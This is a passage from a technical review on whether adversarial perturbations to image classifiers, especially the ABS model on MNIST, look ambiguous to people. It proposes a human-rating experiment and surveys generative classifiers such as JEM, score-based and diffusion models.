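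Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people chose the machine's digit only 16% of the time on average. Guessing among the nine remaining digits would give 11.1%. This small difference is compatible with nearly everyone scoring above chance. Someone with a 16% chance of agreeing with the machine on each of 100 images has about an 89% chance of scoring above 11.1%, and someone who guesses blindly has more than a 40% chance. Counting the people who beat chance therefore makes a weak tendency look like near-universal agreement.

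A bigger problem for our purposes is that people can't choose the original digit, which a test of ambiguity has to allow. If an altered 4 still looks like a perfectly clear 4, they have to name another digit anyway, and even the faintest resemblance to a 9 will affect the results.

Agreement also depends on which alternative labels people are offered. In one experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used ten abstract patterns that a photograph classifier had confidently labelled as objects. People picked the network's label from four options 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random. When the other three labels were chosen to share visible features with the pattern, people picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. For patterns made to fool an MNIST classifier, agreement was at or just above chance. The wording of the question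 seems to matter less. When Zhou and Firestone offered 48 labels, average agreement was about 10% whether they asked people to think like a machine or asked "What is this?"

### Attacks that people read as the target digit

The experiment closest to a test of ABS used a model that, like ABS, reconstructs the digit. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, started with a capsule network that checks its answers by reconstructing the image, and added further checks. One feeds the reconstruction back into the classifier and flags the image if the answer changes. To pass all the checks, an attacker may have to draw something like the target digit. Qin and colleagues call such an attack "deflected" because, if people also read an altered 0 as an 8, the network has made no mistake.

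The researchers tested this on photographs of house numbers, changing each pixel by up to 16/255. People recruited online labelled 1,500 images, with five people per image and no time limit. Some of the images came from attacks that the researchers had developed on a substitute network and that fooled the capsule network without being detected. People labelled 69.7% of these as the target digit, compared with 14.3% for similar attacks on an ordinary convolutional network.

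It's unclear what these are percentages of. Qin and colleagues describe them as shares of "uniformly labeled images", which suggests that they excluded any image on which the five people disagreed, though a test for ambiguity should count those images. The sample was also selective, because participants saw only successful attacks that had escaped detection. Attacks from the substitute network produced the target answer only 29% to 37% of the time.

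An image that everyone reads as an 8 has already crossed the human boundary between 0 and 8. The result is good evidence that attacks on this network change images in a direction that makes sense to people. But the claim for ABS is about the point along the way where the model changes its answer, and this result doesn't show where that point is for this network. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the undetected attacks did not reliably resemble the target class.

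### Small changes to photographs

In 2018, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that perturbations can sway people slightly even when the picture's content hasn't changed. They added a first layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blurring of the eye, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns to limit further visual processing. They then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

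People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on unaltered ones. Dujmović and colleagues estimated that accuracy fell by less than 10%. Any visible noise might have the same effect, so Elsayed and colleagues included two controls. In one, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its size and texture but broke its relation to the object. People made fewer mistakes with this version than with the perturbation the right way up. In the other, both of the available answers were wrong. For example, people had to call an aeroplane either a cat or a dog, and they more often chose the animal that the perturbation targeted.

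Elsayed and colleagues say that people would generally have given the original answer if they had had unlimited time. Brief viewing is a sensitive test for slight bias, but an image that looks like a 9 only when flashed for 63 milliseconds isn't ambiguous in the sense that matters for ABS. In a later study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, a partly overlapping group, also found that subtle changes could influence people's choices.

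In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects by using adversarially trained networks to design the changes. People saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. The researchers allowed L2 changes of up to 30, which averages about 0.08 per colour value. ABS's median perturbation on MNIST, 2.3 spread over 784 pixels, also averages about 0.08 per pixel.

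The direction of the change mattered a great deal. In the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, random changes of length 30 raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%. Changes of the same length designed with a standard network also had very little effect. Changes designed with a network trained to resist L2 changes of 3 moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original category. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

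Blending in a real photograph of the target category, with the same limit on the change, had no effect. Two photographs are typically about 132 apart, so a change of 30 takes an image less than a quarter of the way to another. Gaussian KDE's perturbations go roughly halfway between two reference digits, so people could still find those perturbed digits ambiguous.

People needed about twice as large a change as the networks to reach the same rate of altered answers, which is the most relevant finding for the ambiguity test. Robust training had brought the networks' boundaries much closer to people's, but the two still differed. Gaziv and colleagues varied the limit on the change in fixed steps and didn't look for each picture's minimal perturbation, but their result suggests that people would usually still see the original animal in an image on one of these networks' boundaries.

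The researchers also made pictures aimed at two categories at once, to split people's answers evenly. This often worked, though imperfectly, and the features of the two categories were often intermingled rather than side by side. A model can therefore make an image ambiguous to people by placing it between two categories, as the claim for ABS requires. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the perturbations changed people's answers, so the result did not depend on a very short glimpse.

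### Digits made to divide people

In the large digit experiment by Wei and colleagues, one group of people judged whether each of about 20,000 synthetic images was a digit at all, before another group named the digits. The researchers trained a network to predict these judgements (rank correlation 0.80) and used it to screen the images for the main experiment. Screening makes sense when the aim is to collect ambiguous digits, but in a test of ABS it would remove images that people don't see as digits, and so hide one of the main ways the model could fail.

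Some pairs of digits were far easier to blend than others. More than 35% of the images aimed at 1 and 7, 1 and 2, or 4 and 9 divided people between the two intended digits, compared with less than 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, or 7 and 8. A classifier whose smallest perturbations mostly turn 4s into 9s could therefore look more human-like than one that more often turns 7s into 8s, so any comparison between models has to account for which digits are involved.

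People also tended to respond more slowly to images they disagreed about more (rank correlation 0.55). Recording response times in a direct test would take little extra effort, although a damaged digit can also slow people down.

### Choosing models and making the images

A direct test of ABS should include other models that have a real chance of passing. The most important is Gaussian KDE, which relies on pixel distance as ABS does but synthesises nothing. A network trained against L2 attacks should also be included, because it neither relies on pixel distance nor synthesises anything, yet may have perturbations that make sense to people. The test should also include the ordinary CNN and the Madry model. Schott and colleagues judged that both failed, so if people find their images ambiguous, either the test is flawed or that judgement was wrong. Training several copies of each model would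 show how much the results vary by chance.

The experimenter draws 100 test digits at random, ten of each kind, from those that every model classifies correctly. For each model, the experimenter runs several different attacks on each of these digits and keeps δ\*, the successful change with the smallest L2 norm.

The second-shortest perturbation is also worth keeping if it comes from a different kind of attack. If the two are almost the same length but only one looks like a step towards another digit, a slightly better attack could reverse the result.

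Showing people only the finished image would reveal whether they find it ambiguous, but not how far they are from changing their answer. The experimenter therefore takes steps along the line from the original digit to the perturbed one, and continues beyond it:

$$x(t)=x+t\,\delta^{*},\qquad t=0,\;0.5,\;1,\;1.5,\;2,\;3$$

At *t* = 0 the digit is unaltered, and at *t* = 1 the model has just changed its answer. Pixel values cannot go below black or above white, so the length of the change can be less than *t* times the original. The experimenter should record the model's answer at every step, because it can change back at larger *t*.

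### Finding where people switch

For each image, people first name the digit they see or answer "none". They then rate how strongly they see each of the ten digits, from 0% to 100%, and the ratings don't have to add up to 100%. They have no time limit. Nobody tells them which digit the image started as, which model it came from or how that model classifies it.

Here are some invented results for a single 4, which two models both turn into a 9. Any remaining answers named other digits.

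| Step *t* | Model A: "4" | Model A: "9" | Model A: none | Model B: "4" | Model B: "9" | Model B: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 8% | 2% | 98% | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 6% | 95% | 2% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 82% | 3% | 90% | 3% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 92% | 2% | 82% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 2% | 95% | 2% | 48% | 9% | 38% |

Along Model A's line, the model switches at t = 1 and people switch at almost the same point, about t = 1.06, where equal numbers would answer 4 and 9. Along Model B's line, the model also switches at t = 1, but people never do, because as the change grows, the digit becomes unreadable before it becomes a 9.

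To estimate the switch point from all the steps together, the experimenter can fit an S-shaped curve to the share of "9" among the answers that were either 4 or 9:

$$\frac{p_9(t)}{p_4(t)+p_9(t)}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_h)}}$$

Here t_h is the point where people switch and *k* is how abruptly they do so. The model switched too early if t_h is above 1 and too late if it is below 1. When people never switch, as with model B, t_h counts as infinity for that image, and the median over all 100 digits can still be calculated, as with failed attacks.

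### Between two digits or unreadable

A simple index measures how ambiguous the image at t = 1 is between the original digit and the model's new classification. It is twice the share of people who name the original digit or twice the share who name the new one, whichever is smaller.

$$A=2\min(p_{\text{old}},\,p_{\text{new}})$$

The index is 1 when people split evenly between the two digits and 0 when one of them gets no responses. Model A's image scores 2 × 0.40 = 0.80 and model B's scores 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The table adds two more invented images, one damaged and one past the point where people switch to the other digit.

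| Image at *t* = 1 | "4" | "9" | Another digit | None | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway (model A) | 50% | 40% | 4% | 6% | 0.80 |
| Still a 4 (model B) | 95% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 0.04 |
| Damaged 4 | 45% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 0.10 |
| Already a 9 | 8% | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.16 |

Entropy, a common measure of how spread out the answers are, would be a poor choice here because it would rate the damaged 4 as more ambiguous than the halfway image. When "another digit" counts as a single answer, the damaged 4 has an entropy of 1.6 bits and the halfway image 1.5. The index avoids this problem because confusion between a 4 and no digit doesn't raise it. A low index doesn't show why an image failed, so the four shares should be reported with it.

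People might split evenly between 4 and 9 because each person is unsure, or because half are sure of a 4 and half are sure of a 9. Applying the same formula to each person's ratings and then averaging the results distinguishes these cases, because the average is high only if individuals see both digits. The image is near the human boundary in both cases, but the model's uncertainty resembles a single reader's only in the first.

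The index falls quickly on either side of the switch point. Model A's invented results correspond to a slope *k* of about 4. With that slope, and if people answered only 4 or 9, an image for which people switch at t = 1.5 would score only 0.24. If people needed twice the model's change, as Gaziv and colleagues found for photographs, the score would be 0.04. A model could therefore have roughly the right boundary and still score badly, so the switch point is worth measuring too.

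### Controls and numbers of people

Unaltered digits set the baseline. A few test digits are ambiguous to begin with, and a model shouldn't get credit for those. Ten further clear digits, spread through each session, would identify people who aren't paying attention. For occasional lapses, the supplement by Gaziv's group gives a correction that assumes an inattentive person picks among the *N* options at random. If γ is the share of such answers, the corrected share for any option is

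$$p=\frac{\hat p-\gamma/N}{1-\gamma}$$

where p̂ is the observed share. With eleven options and 5% lapses, random answers add less than half a percentage point to each option, so carelessness alone can't produce a high index.

Random changes of the same length as δ\* test whether any change of that size would confuse people. On MNIST this control is rather weak. Random noise of length 2.3 is a faint haze over the whole image, while a perturbation of the same length could be a clearly visible stroke. About half of the noise is also lost because black pixels can't get darker, so the experimenter has to rescale it. The upside-down perturbation that Elsayed and colleagues used is a stronger control. If δ\* closes the top of a 4, flipping it vertically puts the same stroke near the bottom, where it should do much less to suggest a 9.

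The perturbations also have to be comparable in size across models, because ABS's are larger and so easier to see. Each rival's perturbation can be extended to the length of ABS's for the same digit, which would typically make the CNN's about 2.1 times as long. The extended images no longer lie on the rival's boundary, so they test only whether its perturbations point towards another digit. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (Harrington and Deza, 2022) similarly used a measure of perceived image quality to match the distortion in two families of synthetic images before testing people on them.

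Thirty answers per image would be a reasonable number. If half of them are "4", the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 67%, which is wide for a single image but acceptable when averaging over 100 images. Every image needs the same number of answers, because the index comes out too low in small groups. When the population is evenly split, the average index is 0.69 with six people and 0.86 with thirty. To check that the answers are reliable, the experimenter can divide the people at random into two groups, calculate each image's index in each group and see how well the results agree. The same answers would give a noise ceiling for predicting people's choices.

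With one trained copy of each of the five models, the five altered steps come to 2,500 images. Adding 500 random changes, 500 upside-down perturbations, 400 images of matched size and the 100 unaltered digits makes 4,000 images, which need 120,000 answers at 30 per image. Wei and colleagues collected about as many usable answers from 246 people. But nobody should see two versions of the same starting digit here, since someone who has just seen the clean 4 will recognise it in the altered one. Each person can therefore judge only 100 images, so the full experiment would need 1,200 people. A smaller version with only the unaltered digits, the minimal perturbations and their upside-down copies would need 330.

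### Results for and against the claim

The experimenter should fix the pass mark before collecting any answers. One option is to adapt Wei and colleagues' rule and require that at least 80% of people name either of the two digits and at least 20% name each, which means an index of at least 0.4. If "most" of ABS's perturbed digits look ambiguous, more than half should pass. About 60 of the 100 would have to pass to establish this with 95% confidence.

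Schott and colleagues' claim would be strongly supported if ABS reached that number, people's median switch point were close to 1, and few of the upside-down copies passed. The claim would be wrong if people still read most of the images as the original digit, or if they typically needed twice the change to switch. A large share of "none" answers would count against it just as much, even if the researchers had found the same images suggestive. If the upside-down copies passed as often as the real perturbations, the ambiguity would have little to do with where ABS's boundary lies.

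The results would support synthesis as the explanation only if ABS beat both Gaussian KDE and the L2 adversarially trained network on the same starting digits, and kept its lead when the comparison covered only perturbations between the same two digits. If Gaussian KDE did equally well, ABS's perturbations would still be as ambiguous as its makers said, but comparing pixels would be enough to explain that ambiguity. This outcome seems at least as likely as a clear win for ABS, because pixel distance already accounts for much of ABS's behaviour.

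ABS might also pass only for pairs that are easy to blend, such as 4 and 9 or 1 and 7. Its boundary would then match people's only where two digits already look alike, and the original claim would need narrowing to those pairs.

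## Evidence from natural images

ABS and Gaussian KDE predicted people's ratings of controversial digits better than any other model, and both compare images pixel by pixel. They may have done well because they model how images are distributed, or because pixel distance happens to suit MNIST. Photographs can help separate the two explanations, since pixel distance works badly on them.

### What is special about digits

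Nearly every MNIST pixel is black or white, and the background is always empty. The digits are also scaled to a common size and centred, so two people's 4s overlap a good deal. Gaussian KDE, which only measures pixel distance to stored examples, gets 3.21% of the test digits wrong. Golan and colleagues found that it gets 61.21% of CIFAR-10 photographs wrong, while random guessing would get 90% wrong.

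Digits also vary in fewer ways than photographs do. Slant, stroke thickness and a handful of other properties determine most of a digit's appearance, which is presumably why a code of eight numbers is enough for ABS. A photograph of a cat depends on the cat's pose and coat, the light, the camera angle and the background.

Golan and colleagues also point out that handwritten characters are unusual because people produce them by moving their hands. People who can read digits have also written them many times. The same is true of speech, where analysis by synthesis began, because listeners can also talk. People do not produce natural objects such as cats this way, so even if they recognise handwriting by working out how they would have written it, they might recognise objects quite differently.

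### Taking ABS beyond digits

In a preliminary experiment by Schott and colleagues, ABS classified only 54% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (2024) notes that two other studies of generative classifiers built on variational autoencoders reported accuracy below 50%. Li (2018) tested generative classifiers on an easier, two-class task derived from CIFAR-10.

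The ambiguity test is much less meaningful at 54% accuracy. The model already misclassifies 46% of the photographs, so the minimal perturbation for each of those is zero. The median over all photographs would then come from the most fragile 7% or so of the photographs that the model classifies correctly.

E-ABS, An Ju and David Wagner's 2020 extension of ABS, was more robust than both ABS and adversarially trained models on photographs of house numbers and traffic signs. These photographs are in colour, but they show flat symbols with standard shapes, so they are closer to MNIST than to photographs of animals. Ju and Wagner did not compare the model's answers with people's, so the result concerns only robustness.

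*Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, the Berkeley thesis, describes two obstacles to applying ABS to more complex images. One is that a powerful generator can reproduce images unlike any it trained on, so the model for cats might also reproduce a dog. ABS limits this on digits by using a very short code, but a generator with a code that short couldn't reproduce a detailed photograph of a cat.

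The other obstacle is measuring how similar an image is to its redrawing. The thesis reports that a better measure significantly improved generative classifiers on complex images. *Robust 3D-aware Object Classification via Discriminative Render-and-Compare* (2023) also moves away from pixels, using three-dimensional models of objects to reconstruct the features that a neural network extracts from the image. Earlier methods of this type had a separate feature extractor for each class and classified poorly, because they were not trained to make the features useful for telling classes apart. The new model classifies objects and estimates their pose together. It performs well on unusual images, which is again evidence about robustness and not about resemblance to people.

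### A classifier that also learns what photographs look like

Since ABS did not scale to CIFAR-10, Golan and colleagues used a different model for their second experiment. The Joint Energy Model is a single network that learns to tell classes apart and, at the same time, learns which images are likely. It gets both from the same ten raw scores, s_y(x):

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_y(x)}}{\sum_c e^{s_c(x)}},\qquad p(x)=\frac{\sum_c e^{s_c(x)}}{Z}$$

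The first formula is the ordinary softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores. The second depends on their overall level, which ordinary classifier training doesn't constrain. Suppose a model has only two classes, and one image scores 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", while another scores 12 and 10. The model gives "cat" a probability of 88% for both images, but the likelihood it assigns to the second image is about 22,000 times as high.

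Training combines the usual penalty for wrong labels with a generative term that raises the likelihood of real photographs. Nobody can calculate *Z*, the sum of the scores of all possible images, so training instead raises the scores of real photographs and lowers those of images the network generates. This teaches a discriminative network something about what realistic images look like, which adversarial training does less directly.

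The model can also adjust an image before classifying it, by moving the input towards higher likelihood in small steps. Golan and colleagues used 20 such steps and called this version JEM-20. Unlike ABS, JEM-20 doesn't generate a candidate image for each class and compare it with the input. Its results therefore help test whether learning the distribution of images makes a model more human-like, but they provide little evidence about synthesis.

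### People's ratings of controversial photographs

Golan and colleagues compared JEM-20 with six other models. Three were discriminative: a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet, a Wide ResNet and a predictive coding network. Two more were adversarially trained, one against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 and the other against L2 changes of up to 1. The sixth was Gaussian KDE.

The seven models make 21 pairs, and each pair had 20 controversial images, for a total of 420. Thirty people rated these and 60 ordinary test photographs in the same way as for digits. Golan and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 30 new people and 420 new controversial images, and got almost identical results. The table gives the average correlation with the ratings of all 60 people.

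| Model | Test error | All images | Controversial images | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM-20 | 9.71% | 0.434 | 0.351 | 0.827 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 12.97% | 0.387 | 0.340 | 0.696 |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 18.38% | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.622 |
| VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | 4.37% | 0.302 | 0.166 | 0.894 |
| Predictive coding network | 6.66% | 0.274 | 0.208 | 0.812 |
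| Wide ResNet | 6.22% | 0.268 | 0.162 | 0.795 |
| Gaussian KDE | 61.21% | 0.114 | 0.080 | 0.133 |

Across all images, JEM-20 predicted the ratings significantly better than every other model. On the controversial images alone, it did not differ significantly from the two adversarially trained networks, so its overall lead over them comes largely from ordinary photographs. The ImageNet-trained VGG-16 was the best model on ordinary photographs and one of the worst on controversial images. Every model scored significantly below the lower bound of the noise ceiling.

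The most useful comparison is between JEM-20 and the Wide ResNet, because they have the same architecture and Golan and colleagues trained the Wide ResNet with JEM's code, setting the weight of the generative term to zero. The correlation on controversial images was 0.162 for the Wide ResNet and 0.351 for JEM-20, which adds the generative term and 20 adjustment steps. The correlation on ordinary photographs was no lower for JEM-20. No comparison on digits isolates generative training as well, but this one doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the adjustment steps. That would require testing JEM-20's trained network without the steps.

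Adversarial training appears to have helped about as much as a generative term in training, although the two adversarially trained networks have a different architecture. A generative term therefore seems to make a network more human-like, but on photographs it has no clear advantage over adversarial training. On digits, ABS was clearly ahead of the L2 adversarially trained network on controversial images, 0.671 to 0.565.

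Gaussian KDE fell from second place on controversial digits to last place on controversial photographs. When it confidently classified an image as a horse, for example, people usually saw no horse. It still estimates how likely an image is under each class, so estimating likelihoods is not enough to match human perception. The estimates must also be based on a sensible measure of similarity, and pixel distance to stored examples is sensible for digits but not for photographs.

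This makes it harder to draw general conclusions from ABS's success. ABS has better reference images than Gaussian KDE, but it measures the match with the same distance. Nobody has shown that an ABS-style model would predict people's ratings of photographs, and at 54% accuracy it would probably do poorly.

The second experiment also shows that a model can be less robust than another without being less humanlike. JEM-20 predicted people's ratings at least as well as adversarially trained networks did, even though small perturbations fool joint energy models far more easily.

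Golan and colleagues told people to give a category at least 25% if anything in the image reminded them of it, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. This probably led people to report faint resemblances, which may have affected the scores. People had no such encouragement with digits, so the correlations for natural images and digits are difficult to compare.

### An accurate generative classifier that is easy to fool

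By 2021, generative models could classify photographs about as accurately as ordinary networks. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such models were also robust, as ABS had been. Lukas Schott was also one of the ABS paper's two lead authors.

A score-based model learns to turn random noise into an image in many small steps. Running the steps backwards turns an image into noise, and this gives the image's likelihood under each label:

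$$\log p(x\mid y)=\log p_T(x_T)+\int_0^T\nabla\cdot\tilde f(x_t,t,y)\,dt$$

Here x_T is the noise that the model reaches from image *x* when given label *y*, and p_T measures how likely that noise is. The integral corrects for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around the image. The classifier computes this for all ten labels and picks the label with the highest result. Zimmermann and colleagues trained one network that takes the label as an extra input, because separate models for each class, as in ABS, each had only a tenth of the training images and overfitted.

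The generative model classified 95.04% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 95.42% for a similar discriminative network. Two projected gradient descent attacks, one allowing L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 and the other L2 changes of up to 0.5, each succeeded on all 216 photographs tested. The sample was small because one forward and backward pass through the model took about 90 minutes, but with no correct answers among 216, the true accuracy under attack is very unlikely to exceed 2%.

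The model was also only slightly more accurate than the discriminative network on photographs with ordinary corruption, averaging 76.24% against 74.42%. The corruptions included three kinds of added noise, which a model trained to remove noise should handle well. Excluding those three, the model averaged 75.71%, below the discriminative network's 80.21%.

This is strong evidence that a generative classifier need not be robust. Zimmermann and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that the model gave high likelihoods to meaningless blends of two photographs, as earlier generative models had. It gave the blends lower likelihoods than real photographs but was still easy to fool.

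They suggest two reasons why digits might be different. First, ABS's guarantee depends on pixel distance, which is a useful measure on MNIST but a poor one on photographs. Second, Chen and colleagues had found that longer codes made ABS easier to fool, and the score-based model's code has 3,072 numbers, as many as the image itself.

The design of the two classifiers suggests a third reason. Unlike ABS, the score-based classifier feeds the test image into a neural network, and it does so at every step, so an attacker can exploit that network as they would any other.

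The attacker also doesn't have to change the score much. The model's average score on test photographs is 3.11 bits per colour value, or about 9,550 bits for a whole photograph. A lead of 20 bits is enough for near-certainty about the label, and it is about 0.2% of that total.

### Classifiers built from image generators

Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, are closely related to score-based models. They offer another way to classify, which resembles ABS more closely. The classifier adds random noise to the test image and asks the model to remove it, once for each possible class. It then picks the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original:

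$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[w_t\,\lVert x-\tilde x(x_t,y,t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here x_t is the image with noise of strength *t* added, x̃ is the model's reconstruction given the class *y*, and w_t is the weight on noise strength *t*. The result is an average over many random draws of noise.

Like ABS, the method chooses the class whose reconstruction has the smallest squared distance from the image. It can work on photographs partly because all the reconstructions start from the same noisy copy. They share most of the background, so they differ mainly in the part that depends on the class, whereas stored examples compared with a photograph would also differ in their backgrounds.

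These classifiers have done much better under attack than the score-based one. In 2023, Huanran Chen and co-workers reported about 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a diffusion classifier under attacks adapted to it, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. Their classifier first adjusts the image slightly to raise its likelihood, much as JEM-20 does. In 2024 the group proved guarantees for a version that works on noisy copies of the image. For more than 70% of CIFAR-10 photographs, no L2 change smaller than 0.5 could alter its answer. Zimmermann and colleagues' classifier had got every photograph wrong at the same limit.

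Averaging over noise probably accounts for much of the difference. A tiny, carefully chosen perturbation has little effect once much larger random noise covers it, which is also how randomised smoothing protects ordinary networks. If so, part of the robustness comes from the noise rather than the generative model. The 76% figure is less certain than the guarantees, because randomised and very slow classifiers are hard to attack well, and many published defences have failed once someone designed a better attack. None of these results shows whether successful perturbations look meaningful to people.

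### Shapes, shortcuts and shared mistakes

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, compared generative classifiers directly with people. They used three text-to-image models that had not been trained as classifiers. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, and Parti generates an image piece by piece. To classify an image, they gave the model the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by each class name, and picked the class that best explained the image.

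The test images came from 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, blurred photographs and photographs with added noise. Ninety people had already classified them in a laboratory, giving 85,120 answers. Jaini and colleagues compared the models with people on three measures.

Researchers measure shape bias with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. If a model answers "dog" 60 times, "clock" 20 times and something else 20 times, its shape bias is 75%. The average for people is 96%.

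The second measure is accuracy on the altered pictures. The third, error consistency, is the closest to what human likeness means for ABS. It measures whether a model and a person get the same images right and wrong more often than chance would predict. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 88%, they are 6 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so their error consistency is 0.33.

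| Model | Type | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | Generative | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generative | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | Generative | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | Matches images to text | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | Discriminative | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | Discriminative | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained with diffusion noise | Discriminative | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
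| ResNet-50, trained and tested with diffusion noise | Discriminative | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

All three generative classifiers classify by shape rather than texture about as often as people do. The evidence that they make the same mistakes as people is weaker. Imagen has the highest error consistency, but Stable Diffusion only ties with ViT-22B, a very large discriminative network, and Parti scores below both ViT-22B and CLIP. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that Imagen still agrees with people substantially less than people agree with each other. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, however, the generative classifiers' mistakes were more like people's than like those of discriminative networks.

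The last two rows suggest that noise explains part of the shape bias. Noise destroys fine texture before it destroys an object's outline, so a network trained on noisy images learns to rely on shape. Training an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same kind of noise raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%, and adding noise during testing as well raised it to 78%. But its error consistency rose only slightly in the first case and fell in the second, so a human-like preference for shape doesn't guarantee human-like mistakes. Noise can't be the whole explanation for the shape bias, because Parti reached a shape bias of 92% without diffusion.

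The generative classifiers also had weaknesses that people don't share. All three were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and were poor at generating them when prompted. Imagen did badly on pictures that keep only fine detail. Jaini and colleagues attribute Imagen's result partly to how they weighted the different noise strengths, so the classifier's resemblance to people depends partly on choices made outside the generative model.

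One demonstration by Jaini and colleagues comes close to the ambiguity test. They gave image generators the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit, and asked for a reconstruction as each animal. The models drew a duck facing left and a rabbit facing right, as people see them. An ambiguous image should have two good explanations, and the models produced both. But the researchers used only four such pictures and judged the results by eye. They also chose pictures already known to be ambiguous to people, whereas the claim for ABS starts from images that are ambiguous to a model.

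Generative classifiers may also be less prone to shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the grass around it. In 2025, Alexander Li and co-workers reported that diffusion and autoregressive classifiers (the latter generate data piece by piece) did better than the best existing methods on five standard tests where such clues stop working. They argue that a discriminative network can stop learning once the grass predicts the label, while a generative one has to model the cow too. This removes one obvious difference from human recognition, but the tests measure accuracy against fixed labels, not agreement with people.

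A model can classify unusual images accurately or resist attack and still have category boundaries unlike people's. The four photograph classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested in 2026 were all adversarially trained, yet they agreed with people no better than chance on the images that targeted them. Repeating the experiment with a diffusion classifier among the targets would show whether it still agrees with people on images chosen to expose its mistakes.
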